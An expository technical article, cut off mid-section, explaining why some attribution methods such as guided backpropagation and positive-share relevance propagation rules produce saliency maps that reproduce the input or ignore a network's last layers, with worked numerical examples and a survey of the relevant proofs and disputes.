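# When attribution methods reconstruct the input instead of revealing the model's computation

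## What attribution methods claim to show, and how they can fail

An attribution method scores each part of a model's input by its influence on one of the model's outputs. For an image classifier, the parts are pixels, and the scores form a picture the same shape as the image, called a saliency map. For a language model, the parts are tokens (words or pieces of words), and the method is called token attribution. Developers use the scores to find out why a model made a mistake, and users use them to decide whether to trust it. Both uses require scores that depend on the model. But some widely used methods return something close to a copy of the input, such as its edges, and still do so after an experimenter replaces the model's weights with random numbers.

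In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) computed a score for every pixel of a retinal photograph that a network had graded for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. The strongest scores fell on a few spots that looked like lesions, positive around the rim and negative inside, and they concluded that the network attends to the boundary of a lesion. A specialist might rely on that conclusion in a borderline case. But an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model, could also highlight the rims of lesions. These scores support a conclusion about the network only if a network that graded differently would have produced different scores.

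A similar problem can arise with language models. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, course notes from an interpretability research group, gives the example of a model that writes "The key to the cabinets are" instead of "is". A high score on "cabinets" would suggest that the model matched the verb to the wrong noun. But if the attribution method gives high scores to long or unusual words whatever the model does, "cabinets" will score highly anyway, and the developer will repair a fault that may not exist.

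### Choosing an output

An attribution score is always relative to one number that the model computes. In a classifier, this is usually the logit of a class, its raw score before the softmax function turns all the class scores into probabilities. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), which introduced gradient saliency maps for deep image classifiers, uses the logit rather than the probability because a class's probability can rise just because the other classes' scores fall.

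In a language model the chosen output is usually the logit or the log-probability of the next token. For an answer of several tokens $r_1, r_2, \ldots$ the log-probabilities add up:

$$S(x)=\sum_j \log P(r_j \mid x, r_{<j})$$

*ABLE* (2026), a method for comparing language models by their attributions, applies this sum to each option of a multiple-choice question. A score can change sign when a different output is chosen. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023), which describes a software library, gives the example of a prompt about Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida. Palm Coast scores 1.08 for the word "Golfing" and −0.88 for "Hiking".

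Users can also explain the difference between two outputs, such as the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) presents this contrastive form as a remedy for a problem with large vocabularies, where many near-equivalent tokens compete for probability, so the scores for any single token mix reasons of grammar with reasons of meaning.

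### The basic formulas

Write $S$ for the chosen output and $x$ for the input, a list of numbers. The gradient explanation is the list of derivatives

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x)=\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

The $i$-th entry of the gradient is the rate at which the output $S(x)$ changes as $x_i$ changes slightly. The reason for using the gradient for attribution comes from linear models. If $S(x)=w\cdot x+b$, the weights $w$ show how strongly each pixel affects the output. A deep network is nonlinear, but near any given image a linear function approximates it, and the gradient gives that function's weights.

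Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the input, entry by entry:

$$E_{\text{g×i}}(x)=x\odot\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

Multiplying the gradient by the input turns sensitivity into an estimate of contribution. It also puts the input directly into the explanation, so a pixel with value zero scores zero whatever the weights are.

Both formulas fail where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function $f(x)=1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU is the common network unit that passes positive values and outputs zero for the rest. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the function rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x=2$ its gradient is zero, so the only input gets no credit for the whole change. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input:

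$$E_{\text{IG},i}(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial S(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 0, the slope in the example is 1 over half the path and 0 over the other half. The average slope is 1/2, and the score is 2 × 1/2 = 1, the full change. In general, the scores add up to $S(x)-S(x')$, a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral by adding up gradients at points along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough.

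The baseline represents an absence of information and is commonly a black image or, for text, embeddings of all zeros. The choice of baseline affects the scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the input (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each input a score of 1/2. From (1, 0), the scores are 0 and 1, because only $x_2$ changes between the baseline and the input. Both results are correct for their own baselines, so disagreement between two attributions does not by itself show that either has failed.

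Other methods need no gradient. Occlusion deletes or masks one part of the input and records the drop in the output. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) refines this by keeping the token's place and averaging over every token that could fill it, weighted by the model's own probabilities. Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, average how much the output changes when a part is added, over every order in which the parts could be added. The number of evaluations needed for an exact calculation doubles with each additional part.

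Two other kinds of method change the backward pass, the layer-by-layer calculation that yields a gradient. Guided backpropagation adds a step that discards negative signals at every ReLU. Relevance propagation uses rules to divide the output score into shares and pass them back through the layers.

### One number per token

Gradient attribution needs an extra step for text. A language model converts each token into an embedding, a long vector of numbers, so the gradient for a token is also a vector, and software has to reduce it to a single score. Suppose an embedding has only two entries, (2, 1), and its gradient is (3, −4). The length of the gradient (its $L_2$ norm) is 5. The mean of its entries is −0.5. Its dot product with the embedding, which is the token's gradient × input score, is 6 − 4 = 2. The same gradient can therefore give a token a large unsigned score, a slightly negative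 one or a positive one, depending on the reduction method.

Attribution methods can disagree about the same token. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a film-review sentence that a classifier built on BERT, an earlier language model, had labelled by sentiment. The token "eastwood" gets the highest score in the sentence from the $L_2$ norm of the gradient, the lowest from gradient × input, and a middling one from Integrated Gradients. A developer who suspects that the classifier reacts to people's names could find that suspicion supported or refuted, depending on the method.

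### Faithfulness and input reconstruction

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and separates it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. People expect a good explanation to pick out the object in a photograph or the striking word in a sentence, and these parts often have surface salience, meaning that sharp edges, rarity or repetition make them stand out whatever the model does.

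An explanation has three ingredients, and it helps to write them all down: $E(x, M, o)$, where $x$ is the input, $M$ the model and $o$ the output under explanation. Input reconstruction is the failure in which $E$ depends mostly on $x$. In symbols, there is some function $g$ of the input alone such that

$$E(x,M,o)\approx g(x)$$

across the models and outputs that one might substitute. The function $g$ may return the image itself, its outlines, or the rare words of a text. Dependence on the input is no fault in itself, since a faithful explanation of a different photograph should usually look different. The fault lies in the missing dependence on $M$ and $o$.

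A saliency map can be correct even if it looks the same for a trained network and an untrained one. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give the example of handwritten digits, where the digit is the only object in the picture. Both networks may produce a map that covers the digit, and for the trained network that map is probably right. The similarity then comes from the picture and is not evidence against the method. To test whether the picture or the method causes the similarity, an experimenter can use pictures with two objects, only one of which determines the label.

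An attribution map can be noisy and still be exactly right. The gradient of a linear model with random weights, for example, is those random weights. Plain gradient maps of deep networks are often speckled and harder to read than the clean maps of guided backpropagation, but they are not necessarily worse explanations. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) compared the two on a trained image classifier. Selecting a different class changed the noisy gradient maps greatly but hardly changed the clean ones.

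A map can be class-insensitive, meaning that it stays nearly the same when the user selects a different output, without being a reconstruction of the input. For example, if a classifier has two classes whose logits are always equal and opposite, their gradients differ only in sign. The common practice of displaying absolute values then produces the same picture for both classes, although that picture still consists entirely of the model's weights. A method may also lose information about the class in the last layers of a network while still reflecting what the early layers have learned. Diagnosing reconstruction therefore requires varying the model as well as the class.

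### Two linear models and an edge detector

A strip of four pixels is enough to show the difference. The input is $x=(1,1,4,4)$, two dark pixels followed by two bright ones. Model A has the weights (2, 0, 1, 0), so it uses only the first and third pixels. Model B has the weights (0, 2, 0, 1), so it uses only the second and fourth. Each model multiplies the pixels by its weights and adds up the results, and both output 6. The edge detector computes how much each pixel differs from the one to its left, with zero for the first.

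| Explanation | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, model A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient, model B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient × input, model A | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Gradient × input, model B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Edge detector, either model | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The gradient returns the weights, so it differs between the models. Gradient × input differs too, and its entries add up to the output of 6. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives the same numbers here, because the gradient of a linear model is constant along the path. (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, print half these values for a linear model, having let an extra factor of $\alpha$ into the integral. Completeness rules the half out, though the pattern of the map is unaffected.)

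The edge detector gives the same picture for both models. It looks like a good explanation of model A, where pixel 3 contributes 4 of the 6 points, but that pixel has no effect in model B. Someone who examined only model A would not notice the problem.

The input also influences gradient × input maps, but less strongly. Both models put their larger weight on a dark pixel, yet each map's largest entry is on a bright one. The maps correctly show how much each pixel contributes to the sum, but a viewer who read them as showing what each model had learned would partly be seeing the brightness of the image.

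### What each kind of evidence can establish

For linear models, a line of algebra shows that the gradient formula includes the model's weights, while the edge detector formula does not. Such a proof establishes what a rule must do for every model that meets the proof's assumptions. For deep networks, the conclusions depend heavily on those assumptions. For example, the central results of Nie and colleagues are about networks with random weights, so extending them to trained networks requires further argument.

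Randomization tests check whether an explanation changes when an experimenter replaces the model's weights or retrains the model on shuffled labels. In the example, swapping A for B changes the gradient map but not the edge detector's picture. Passing such a test is only weak evidence that a map explains the model's computation, since a map of noise generated from the weights would also pass.

To test whether an attribution map is correct, and not merely responsive, experimenters can plant a cause so that they know the right answer in advance. Bastings and colleagues inserted special tokens into their training texts and made those tokens determine the label. They confirmed that the classifier had learned to use the tokens, then checked whether each method ranked them first. This approach reliably establishes the right answer, but only for causes simple enough to plant.

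Removal tests work on ordinary inputs and measure whether attribution scores predict the effects of edits. Setting pixel 3 to zero lowers model A's output from 6 to 2 and leaves model B's at 6. For language models, *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) describes two versions of the test. One replaces the embeddings of the top-scoring tokens with zeros and measures how much the probability of the correct next token changes. The other replaces the embeddings of all the remaining tokens and checks whether that probability stays the same. But the edited input may resemble nothing in the training data. Huang and Chan (2026) note in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that a model may not reason about such text as it does about whole sentences, so a large drop can reflect damage to the input as well as the importance of the removed tokens.

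An input-only baseline is an explanation produced from the input alone, without consulting the model. A method's score counts as evidence about the model only if it beats this baseline. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) compares methods for explaining language models' outputs sentence by sentence. It reports that simple string matching was among the higher-scoring methods on a cosine-similarity measure, because the measure rewards shared words. The four-pixel strip has the same problem, since the edge detector and gradient × input pick the same top pixel on model A.

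## Proofs that altered backward passes recover the image or ignore the last layers

For a linear model, the formula shows whether an explanation depends on the weights. Deep networks need longer arguments, and two exist for methods that alter the backward pass. Nie and colleagues proved that guided backpropagation approximately returns the image when the network's weights are random. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, proved that under certain relevance propagation rules the last layers of a network lose their influence on the attribution map. Both failures produce clean maps that are insensitive to the class, but their causes differ, so a fix for one may not help with the other.

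### Three rules at a ReLU

At a ReLU, the backward pass can depend on the value $a$ that entered the unit when the network processed the image and on the signal $R$ that arrives from the layer above.

The plain gradient passes $R$ on if $a$ is positive and blocks it otherwise, because a unit stuck at zero has no effect on the output. DeconvNet, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced to visualise what a network's units respond to, ignores $a$ and passes $R$ on only if $R$ is positive. Guided backpropagation requires both numbers to be positive. Four units are enough to show the difference:

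| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value entering the unit, $a$ | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Signal from above, $R$ | 5 | 4 | −3 | −6 |
| Passed on by the plain gradient | 5 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Passed on by DeconvNet | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Passed on by guided backpropagation | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, introduced guided backpropagation to show which part of an image excites a given unit. They had built a network without max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window. DeconvNet normally uses a record of where those values were, and without it gave no sharp, recognisable picture for the higher layers. Adding the gradient's condition on $a$ solved the problem. They kept DeconvNet's block on negative signals because those signals come from units that reduce the activation under study. They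 acknowledged that the result is not a true gradient. They compared the methods by how sharp and clean the pictures looked, but a method that merely copied the image would also produce sharp pictures.

Linear models cannot reveal the problem. They contain no ReLUs, so all three rules give the same map.

### Why guided backpropagation returns the image

Nie and colleagues analysed a small convolutional network with random weights. It cuts the image $x$ into $J$ overlapping patches $y^{(1)},\ldots,y^{(J)}$ and compares each patch with $N$ filters $w^{(1)},\ldots,w^{(N)}$. Each filter is a list of $p$ weights, one for each value in a patch. A ReLU follows, and then a fully connected layer with weights $V$ produces the class logits:

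$$f_k(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{J}V_{ij,k}\,\text{ReLU}\!\left(w^{(i)}\cdot y^{(j)}\right)$$

They call this a three-layer network, counting the input as a layer. Every entry of $V$ and of the filters is drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $c$.

Now run guided backpropagation from the logit of class $k$. The signal that arrives at filter $i$ and patch $j$ is $V_{ij,k}$, and the rule keeps it only if it is positive and the filter responded to the patch. The contribution of patch $j$ to the map is therefore

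$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{ReLU}(V_{ij,k})\;w^{(i)}\;\mathbb{1}\!\left[w^{(i)}\cdot y^{(j)}>0\right]$$

where the last factor is 1 if the filter responded and 0 if it did not. With many filters, this sum is close to $N$ times its average term. Since $V$ and the filters are independent, the average of the product is the product of two averages.

The average of $\text{ReLU}(V_{ij,k})$ is $c/\sqrt{2\pi}$, which is positive and the same for every class, so at this step the map stops depending on the class.

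To find the average of the responding filters, choose coordinates in which one axis points along the patch. A filter responds exactly when its component along that axis is positive. Its other components are as often negative as positive, so they cancel out over many filters, and only the component along the patch survives:

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[w\,\mathbb{1}[w\cdot y>0]\right]=\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}\approx 0.399\,c\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

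A patch of two pixels, $y=(3,4)$, has length 5, so $y/\lVert y\rVert=(0.6,0.8)$. With $c=1$, the average of the responding filters is about (0.24, 0.32). The filters were random and unrelated to the patch, but their average reproduces its direction because the ReLU selected those that happened to point roughly the same way.

A brighter patch (6, 8) gives the same result, (0.24, 0.32). The calculation recovers each patch only up to its length. To get from there to the whole image, the proof assumes that all patches have the same length and ignores the image's borders. Overlapping patches then add up to a multiple of $x$, which is the theorem's conclusion: for large $N$, the map is approximately the image, whatever the class. Real photographs contain dim patches and bright ones. Without the equal-length assumption, the map value at each pixel is the pixel's own value multiplied by the sum of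 $1/\lVert y\rVert$ over the patches that contain it, so dim regions come back relatively brighter. The result is a picture with its local brightness evened out, which is still easy to recognise as the original. (Nie and colleagues thank Leon Sixt, the first author of *When Explanations Lie*, for finding an error in their proof of this theorem.)

The same calculation shows why the other two rules fail to recover anything here. The plain gradient keeps the negative values of $V$ as well as the positive ones, and together they average zero, so the recovered patch gets a weight of zero. DeconvNet keeps only positive $V$ but includes all the filters, whether or not they respond, and the filters average zero. Only random fluctuation remains in either case, and Nie and colleagues proved that both maps approach Gaussian noise. Noise is the correct result for the plain gradient, as it is for a linear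 model with random weights.

### Small filters

The argument replaces a sum over filters with an average, which is accurate only if there are enough filters. An error of $\epsilon$ requires on the order of $p/\epsilon^2$ filters, where $p$ is the number of weights in each filter. A filter covering 3 × 3 pixels in three colours has 27 weights, so an error of 0.1 requires a few thousand filters. A unit connected to every value of a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 weights, so the same error requires about 15 million units. Convolutional networks meet the requirement more easily because each filter covers only a small patch.

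Nie and colleagues checked this with a photograph of a tabby cat. In a random convolutional network with 256 filters of 7 × 7 pixels, guided backpropagation gave a recognisable cat, while the plain gradient and DeconvNet gave noise. In a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units, all three gave noise. When they shrank the image to 64 × 64 pixels and increased the hidden layer to 70,000 units, the picture improved but was still worse than the one from a convolutional network with only 64 filters.

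The formula does not fully explain this last result, since 70,000 units for 12,288 input values is a better ratio than 64 filters for 147 weights. Overlap between patches probably helps. With 7 × 7 filters moved two pixels at a time, each pixel lies in about a dozen patches and is multiplied by a different filter weight in each, so summing the patches averages out more of the noise.

### Pooling and depth

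DeconvNet failed in the small network because it did not distinguish the filters that had responded from those that had not. Max-pooling supplies this information. During the backward pass, a pooling layer sends the signal only to the position that held the largest value in its window, which usually belongs to a filter that responded. With max-pooling, DeconvNet therefore averages nearly the same filters as guided backpropagation and recovers the image in the same way. When Nie and colleagues added a pooling layer to their random network, the DeconvNet map changed from noise to a recognisable cat. This also explains what Springenberg and colleagues saw in their network without pooling.

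The match is imperfect because a window may contain no positive value, or several, of which pooling keeps only one. Adding more filters does not remove these errors, and Nie and colleagues suggest that the errors cause the odd texture in DeconvNet maps.

For deeper random networks, they argue that the signal reaching the first hidden layer still behaves like independent Gaussian noise with mean zero, so the small-network calculation applies again. This step is weaker than the rest. They treat each weight as independent of whether its unit responded, because one weight among many hardly affects the response. But a patch is recovered entirely by adding up many such small dependences, so the proof cannot neglect them one layer higher.

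Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, take the dependence into account. They prove that if the signal arriving at a hidden layer resembles that layer's activations, the map below it resembles the image more closely than it would with an unrelated signal. The proof assumes that the weight vectors of the layer's units have equal lengths and are at right angles. Random weights in high dimensions nearly satisfy this, but trained weights do so less well. On VGG-16, a standard 16-layer image classifier, they replaced the plain gradient with the altered rules one layer at a time, starting at the top, and the cosine similarity between the map and the image rose as they did so. Depth therefore seems to help recover the image.

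They also replace the Gaussian assumption with a weaker one, that the filters have no preferred direction. To test which assumption matters, they gave VGG-16 random weights from three distributions: a Gaussian, a non-Gaussian ring-shaped distribution with no preferred direction, and a uniform distribution over a box, which favours the corners. The maps from the ring were about as close to the image as those from the Gaussian, while the maps from the box were clearly less close and had distorted colours.

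### What training changes

Neither proof covers a trained network, whose filters point in preferred directions. The first layer of a trained image classifier is mostly edge detectors. A smooth patch of sky activates few of them, so it disappears from the guided backpropagation map, while edges remain. Higher layers remove more patches. Nie and colleagues call this partial image recovery. They compared such maps with the output of an edge detector like the one applied to the four-pixel strip, and the two looked much alike, except that guided backpropagation also removed some of the background.

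The trained filters therefore do shape the map. To explain why the class does not, Nie and colleagues looked at the first fully connected layer of a trained VGG-16. They picked two of its units and found that the histograms of their incoming weights were almost identical narrow bell curves. From this they infer that every unit in the layer sends back approximately the same picture, $F_{\text{conv}}(x)$, which depends on the image and the convolutional filters. Guided backpropagation combines these pictures using only positive weights. Selecting another class changes the weights, but a positive mixture of near-identical pictures stays the same:

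$$E(x,M,k)\approx F_{\text{conv}}(x)\quad\text{for every class }k$$

This argument rests on an observation, not a theorem. Two units can have the same histogram but quite different individual weights, so the inference holds only if those differences average out. The experiments on trained networks provide more of the support for the conclusion.

In one experiment, Nie and colleagues took 10,000 ImageNet photographs, chose two classes at random for each, and measured the distance between the two classes' attribution maps. The average distance was far larger for the plain gradient than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet, in both a trained VGG-16 and one with random weights. The small distances are the informative result, because two maps of pure noise would also be far apart.

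In another experiment, a tiny adversarial perturbation to the image made VGG-16 classify a panda as a busby, a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed considerably, but the maps from guided backpropagation and DeconvNet stayed almost the same, so a user would have found no trace of the error in them.

They also loaded VGG-16's trained weights up to a certain layer and left the later layers random. Each additional block of trained convolutional layers removed more of the background from the guided backpropagation map. Once all the convolutional blocks were trained, the map looked almost the same whether the fully connected layers, which turn the detected features into a decision, were trained or random.

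### An attempt to avoid the proof

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, proposed a stricter filter called RectGrad. At each ReLU, it multiplies the unit's activation by the arriving signal and passes the signal on only if the product exceeds a threshold, usually a high percentile of that layer's products. With a threshold of zero, RectGrad equals guided backpropagation multiplied by the input, except for a final step that removes negative scores.

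They argued that the image-recovery proof does not apply to RectGrad because the products are not Gaussian and the threshold varies from layer to layer. They also reported that its maps changed under adversarial attacks. But their own comparison gives some reason for caution, since thresholds between the 20th and 80th percentiles all produced nearly the same map as guided backpropagation multiplied by the input. Sixt and colleagues later tested RectGrad with the threshold at the 98th percentile and found that its maps were also insensitive to the parameters of later layers, so the method can have this problem even if it falls outside the proof's assumptions. Zheng and colleagues treat RectGrad, guided backpropagation and several relevance propagation rules as one kind of filter, which removes negative terms from the backward pass and so makes the map look more like the image.

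### Rules that pass back only positive shares

In relevance propagation, a unit's relevance is the part of the output score that has reached it on the way down. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 12 and received contributions of 3, 1 and −1 from three units below. (A contribution is a unit's activation multiplied by the connecting weight.) The rules differ in how they treat the negative contribution:

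| Rule | Share of the unit contributing 3 | Share of the unit contributing 1 | Share of the unit contributing −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z^+$ | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| LRP-z | 12 | 4 | −4 |
| LRP-αβ with α = 2, β = 1 | 18 | 6 | −12 |

Each row adds up to 12. The $z^+$ rule ignores negative contributions and divides the relevance in proportion to the positive ones. LRP-z divides each contribution by the sum of all contributions, which is 3 here. LRP-αβ calculates shares separately for the positive and negative contributions, then multiplies the positive shares by α and subtracts β times the negative shares, with α − β = 1. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the $z^+$ rule. Excitation Backpropagation also uses this rule, and Deep Taylor Decomposition uses it after its ReLU layers.

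For a given image, the shares between two layers form a matrix. Its columns correspond to the units above and its rows to the units below. The complete backward pass multiplies these matrices together:

$$r_0=Z_1^+Z_2^+\cdots Z_n^+\,v$$

Here $v$ is the relevance at the output, which specifies the class, and $r_0$ is the map. Under the $z^+$ rule, all the matrices have nonnegative entries.

Sixt and colleagues proved that a long product of this kind approaches a rank-one matrix, whose columns are all multiples of one vector $c$. Multiplying such a matrix by any vector $v$ gives a multiple of $c$, so the class and the last layers can change only the map's scale or sign. A change of scale is invisible because software rescales the map before displaying it.

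A small matrix shows how quickly this can happen:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^3=\begin{pmatrix}14&13\\13&14\end{pmatrix}$$

The cosine of the angle between the two columns is 4/5 = 0.80 for $A$, 40/41 ≈ 0.976 for $A^2$ and 364/365 ≈ 0.997 for $A^3$. If one class starts from $v=(1,0)$ and another from $v=(0,1)$, their starting vectors are orthogonal, but three layers down their maps are (14, 13) and (13, 14).

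The columns of the first matrix span a cone within the region where all coordinates are non-negative. Each column of the product is a sum of those columns with non-negative weights, so it lies inside the cone. Each further matrix either narrows the cone or leaves it unchanged. The proof uses the cosine of the widest angle between any two columns. This cosine never falls as the chain grows and cannot exceed 1, so it converges. The limit must be 1, because if it were lower, the conditions of the theorem would force the cosine to keep growing by at least a fixed factor, and it could not converge.

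The conditions concern an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices of bounded size. The sequence itself must converge, and its limit must have no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. The identity matrix shows why the last condition is included, since its columns are at right angles and multiplying by it any number of times changes nothing.

Real networks have a finite number of layers, so the speed of convergence matters. Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16. Chains of non-negative matrices converged exponentially fast, even with half their entries set to zero. After seven multiplications, the columns were identical to within rounding error.

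Convolutions slow this convergence. A 1 × 1 convolution does not mix different places in the image, so the columns for different places stay at right angles, and convergence happens separately at each place. The backward pass can still make one region of the map stronger than another but cannot change the pattern within a region. Larger filters overlap and gradually spread the convergence across the image. In the last layers of ResNet-50, a 50-layer classifier, the grid is only 7 × 7, so a few 3 × 3 convolutions cover nearly all of it.

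### Convergence with negative entries

Non-negative entries are sufficient for convergence but not necessary. Changing the signs of the off-diagonal entries of $A$ gives a matrix with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2). Its third power has columns (14, −13) and (−13, 14), which point in nearly opposite directions, so a display of absolute values would look nearly the same for both. By contrast, the columns of every power of the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (1, 1) are at right angles, because this matrix only rotates and scales uniformly.

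PatternNet converges in practice without meeting the positivity condition. It replaces each unit's weights with an estimate, learned from training data, of the direction of the unit's signal. Sixt and colleagues showed that this estimate resembles one step of power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by a matrix until the vector points along the matrix's dominant direction. The patterns in a layer therefore tend to point the same way. For the related method PatternAttribution, they had no proof and relied on measurements from a single set of patterns. They also simulated matrices with a limited share of negative values and found that chains of these matrices still converged.

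### Measuring convergence

To measure convergence in real networks, Sixt and colleagues ran the backward pass twice, each time replacing the relevance at a late layer with different random numbers. At each lower layer they computed the cosine between the two results, which they named cosine similarity convergence. A value of 1 means that the result no longer depends on the starting values, except for scale. They used 200 ImageNet validation images and five random vectors for each.

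On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, every method tested except DeepLIFT and LRP-z converged, most of them to a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. The $z^+$ rule and PatternNet were among the fastest. LRP-αβ also converged with its most common setting, α = 2 and β = 1, despite its negative entries. With α = 5 and β = 4, it converged less on VGG-16, though still considerably on ResNet-50, and its maps were noisier. Even in a six-layer network, the median cosine similarity for the $z^+$ rule exceeded 0.999999.

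Sixt and colleagues computed $z^+$ maps from VGG-16 for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on a picture that contains both a cat and a dog. After they rescaled both maps to run from 0 to 1, the differences over the entire image added up to 0.000371. The converging methods also gave nearly identical maps for the correct class and a randomly chosen one, and they failed the randomization test, the failure that had prompted the investigation.

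LRP-z avoids this convergence because it keeps negative shares. In networks built from ReLUs, linear layers and max-pooling, it is equivalent to gradient × input, and the gradient's chain of matrices did not converge. But keeping negative shares is not enough on its own, since LRP-αβ also keeps them and still converges.

DeepLIFT explains the difference between a network's response to an image and its response to a reference input, such as a blurred copy. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately, and at each linear layer negative weights convert relevance from one sign to the other. Sixt and colleagues removed this conversion, so that positive relevance passed only through positive weights and negative relevance only through negative weights. The theory predicts that both chains of matrices should then converge, since the product of two matrices with no positive entries has no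 negative entries. The modified DeepLIFT did converge. This is good evidence for their explanation, because changing one part of a working method produced the predicted failure.

They offer some reasons why the problem went largely unnoticed. Nobody knows the correct explanation for an ordinary photograph, so people can easily blame a strange map on the network. Standard image collections mostly show one kind of object per picture, which hides class-insensitivity. The problem may also do little harm in some uses, such as finding signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. Researchers have used the $z^+$ rule for this task, where local, low-level features can be enough to predict the disease and there is no competing object.

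### What the repairs fixed

Several developers had noticed that these maps did not depend on the class, and had proposed repairs. One repair, LRP-CMP, uses LRP-z in the final fully connected layers and LRP-αβ in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, randomizing the network's parameters does change the resulting maps, but Sixt and colleagues found that mostly the brightness of whole regions changed, while the fine detail within them stayed the same. The fully connected layers can direct relevance to one region or another, but convergence begins once the relevance enters the convolutional layers. On ResNet-50, the repair did not prevent global convergence. That network has only one fully connected layer, and an averaging step below it sends the same signal to every position on the 7 × 7 grid.

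Contrastive LRP subtracts the map for all the other classes from the map for the chosen class. The two maps are almost the same, so the difference is small, but it does depend on the class. Contrastive Excitation Backpropagation introduces negative values in the last fully connected layer. This also makes the maps more sensitive to the class, but adding fully connected layers beneath that one would remove the effect.

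These repairs can help show which of two objects in a picture favoured a given class. They are much less useful for showing which details of the object mattered, because the lower layers still determine the detail. Sixt and colleagues point to experiments in which a network misclassified a picture of a cat filled in with elephant texture, which suggests that such classifiers rely heavily on texture. The altered backward passes, however, mostly highlight outlines, which is another reason to distrust the detail.

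### Disputed interpretations

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, object to faulting a method for producing similar maps for different classes. An image classifier detects the same features whichever class the user asks about. Only its final layer weighs them differently for each class. On this view, we should expect similar maps, especially from networks trained on pictures of single objects.

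The objection has some force against experiments that only change the class, but it does not affect the rank-one result, which concerns what the backward pass can express. If the product of matrices has converged, the map will look the same even for a network whose last layers rely on entirely different features. The cat and dog picture is also hard to reconcile with the objection, since a network that tells the two animals apart must weigh their features differently at some point. Arras and colleagues also criticise tests that alter the model or its inputs, and they discuss the convergence measure among them. But that measure replaces only the signal in the backward pass and does not change the weights or the image.

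Zheng and colleagues accept that the maps are insensitive but dispute that the rank-one explanation holds in general. Guided backpropagation and RectGrad apply their filters to the signal itself, so their backward passes are not products of fixed non-negative matrices and the theorem does not apply to them. Sixt and colleagues had acknowledged this and described guided backpropagation as a different failure. Zheng and colleagues also argue that if later layers could affect only the scale of a map, no change to their weights should alter the picture. They deleted almost all the weights in the upper layers of VGG-16. In one fully connected layer, for example, they kept 0.25% of the inputs. The maps lost much of their content after these deletions, although they had stayed largely intact when the weights were replaced with random ones.

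This shows that the maps can react to some changes in the later layers, but it does not clearly contradict the theorem. In convolutional layers the convergence is partly local, so a region that receives no relevance from above goes blank, and deleting nearly all the connections may leave many regions without relevance. Such sparse layers can also produce the zero columns and right angles that the theorem excludes.

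Zheng and colleagues conclude that the maps should be read as the part of the image that the network used, not as scores for its pixels. This reading is partly right for a trained network, since the missing background reflects what the convolutional layers filtered out. But the same methods gave maps closer to the image in untrained networks with random weights. A part of the image that appears in the map has passed through the network's filters, but it may not have affected which class the network chose.

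## What theory says about plain gradients and input-weighted scores

The proofs about guided backpropagation and the $z^+$ rule do not cover the plain gradient, gradient × input or Integrated Gradients, which leave the backward pass unaltered. But the image can also reach a saliency map through multiplication. Take the input $x=(0,1,5)$, which is a black pixel, a dark one and a bright one, and two models with unrelated tasks:

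| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, model C | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Gradient, model D | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient × input, model C | 0 | −1 | 5 |
| Gradient × input, model D | 0 | 1 | −5 |
| Absolute value, either model | 0 | 1 | 5 |

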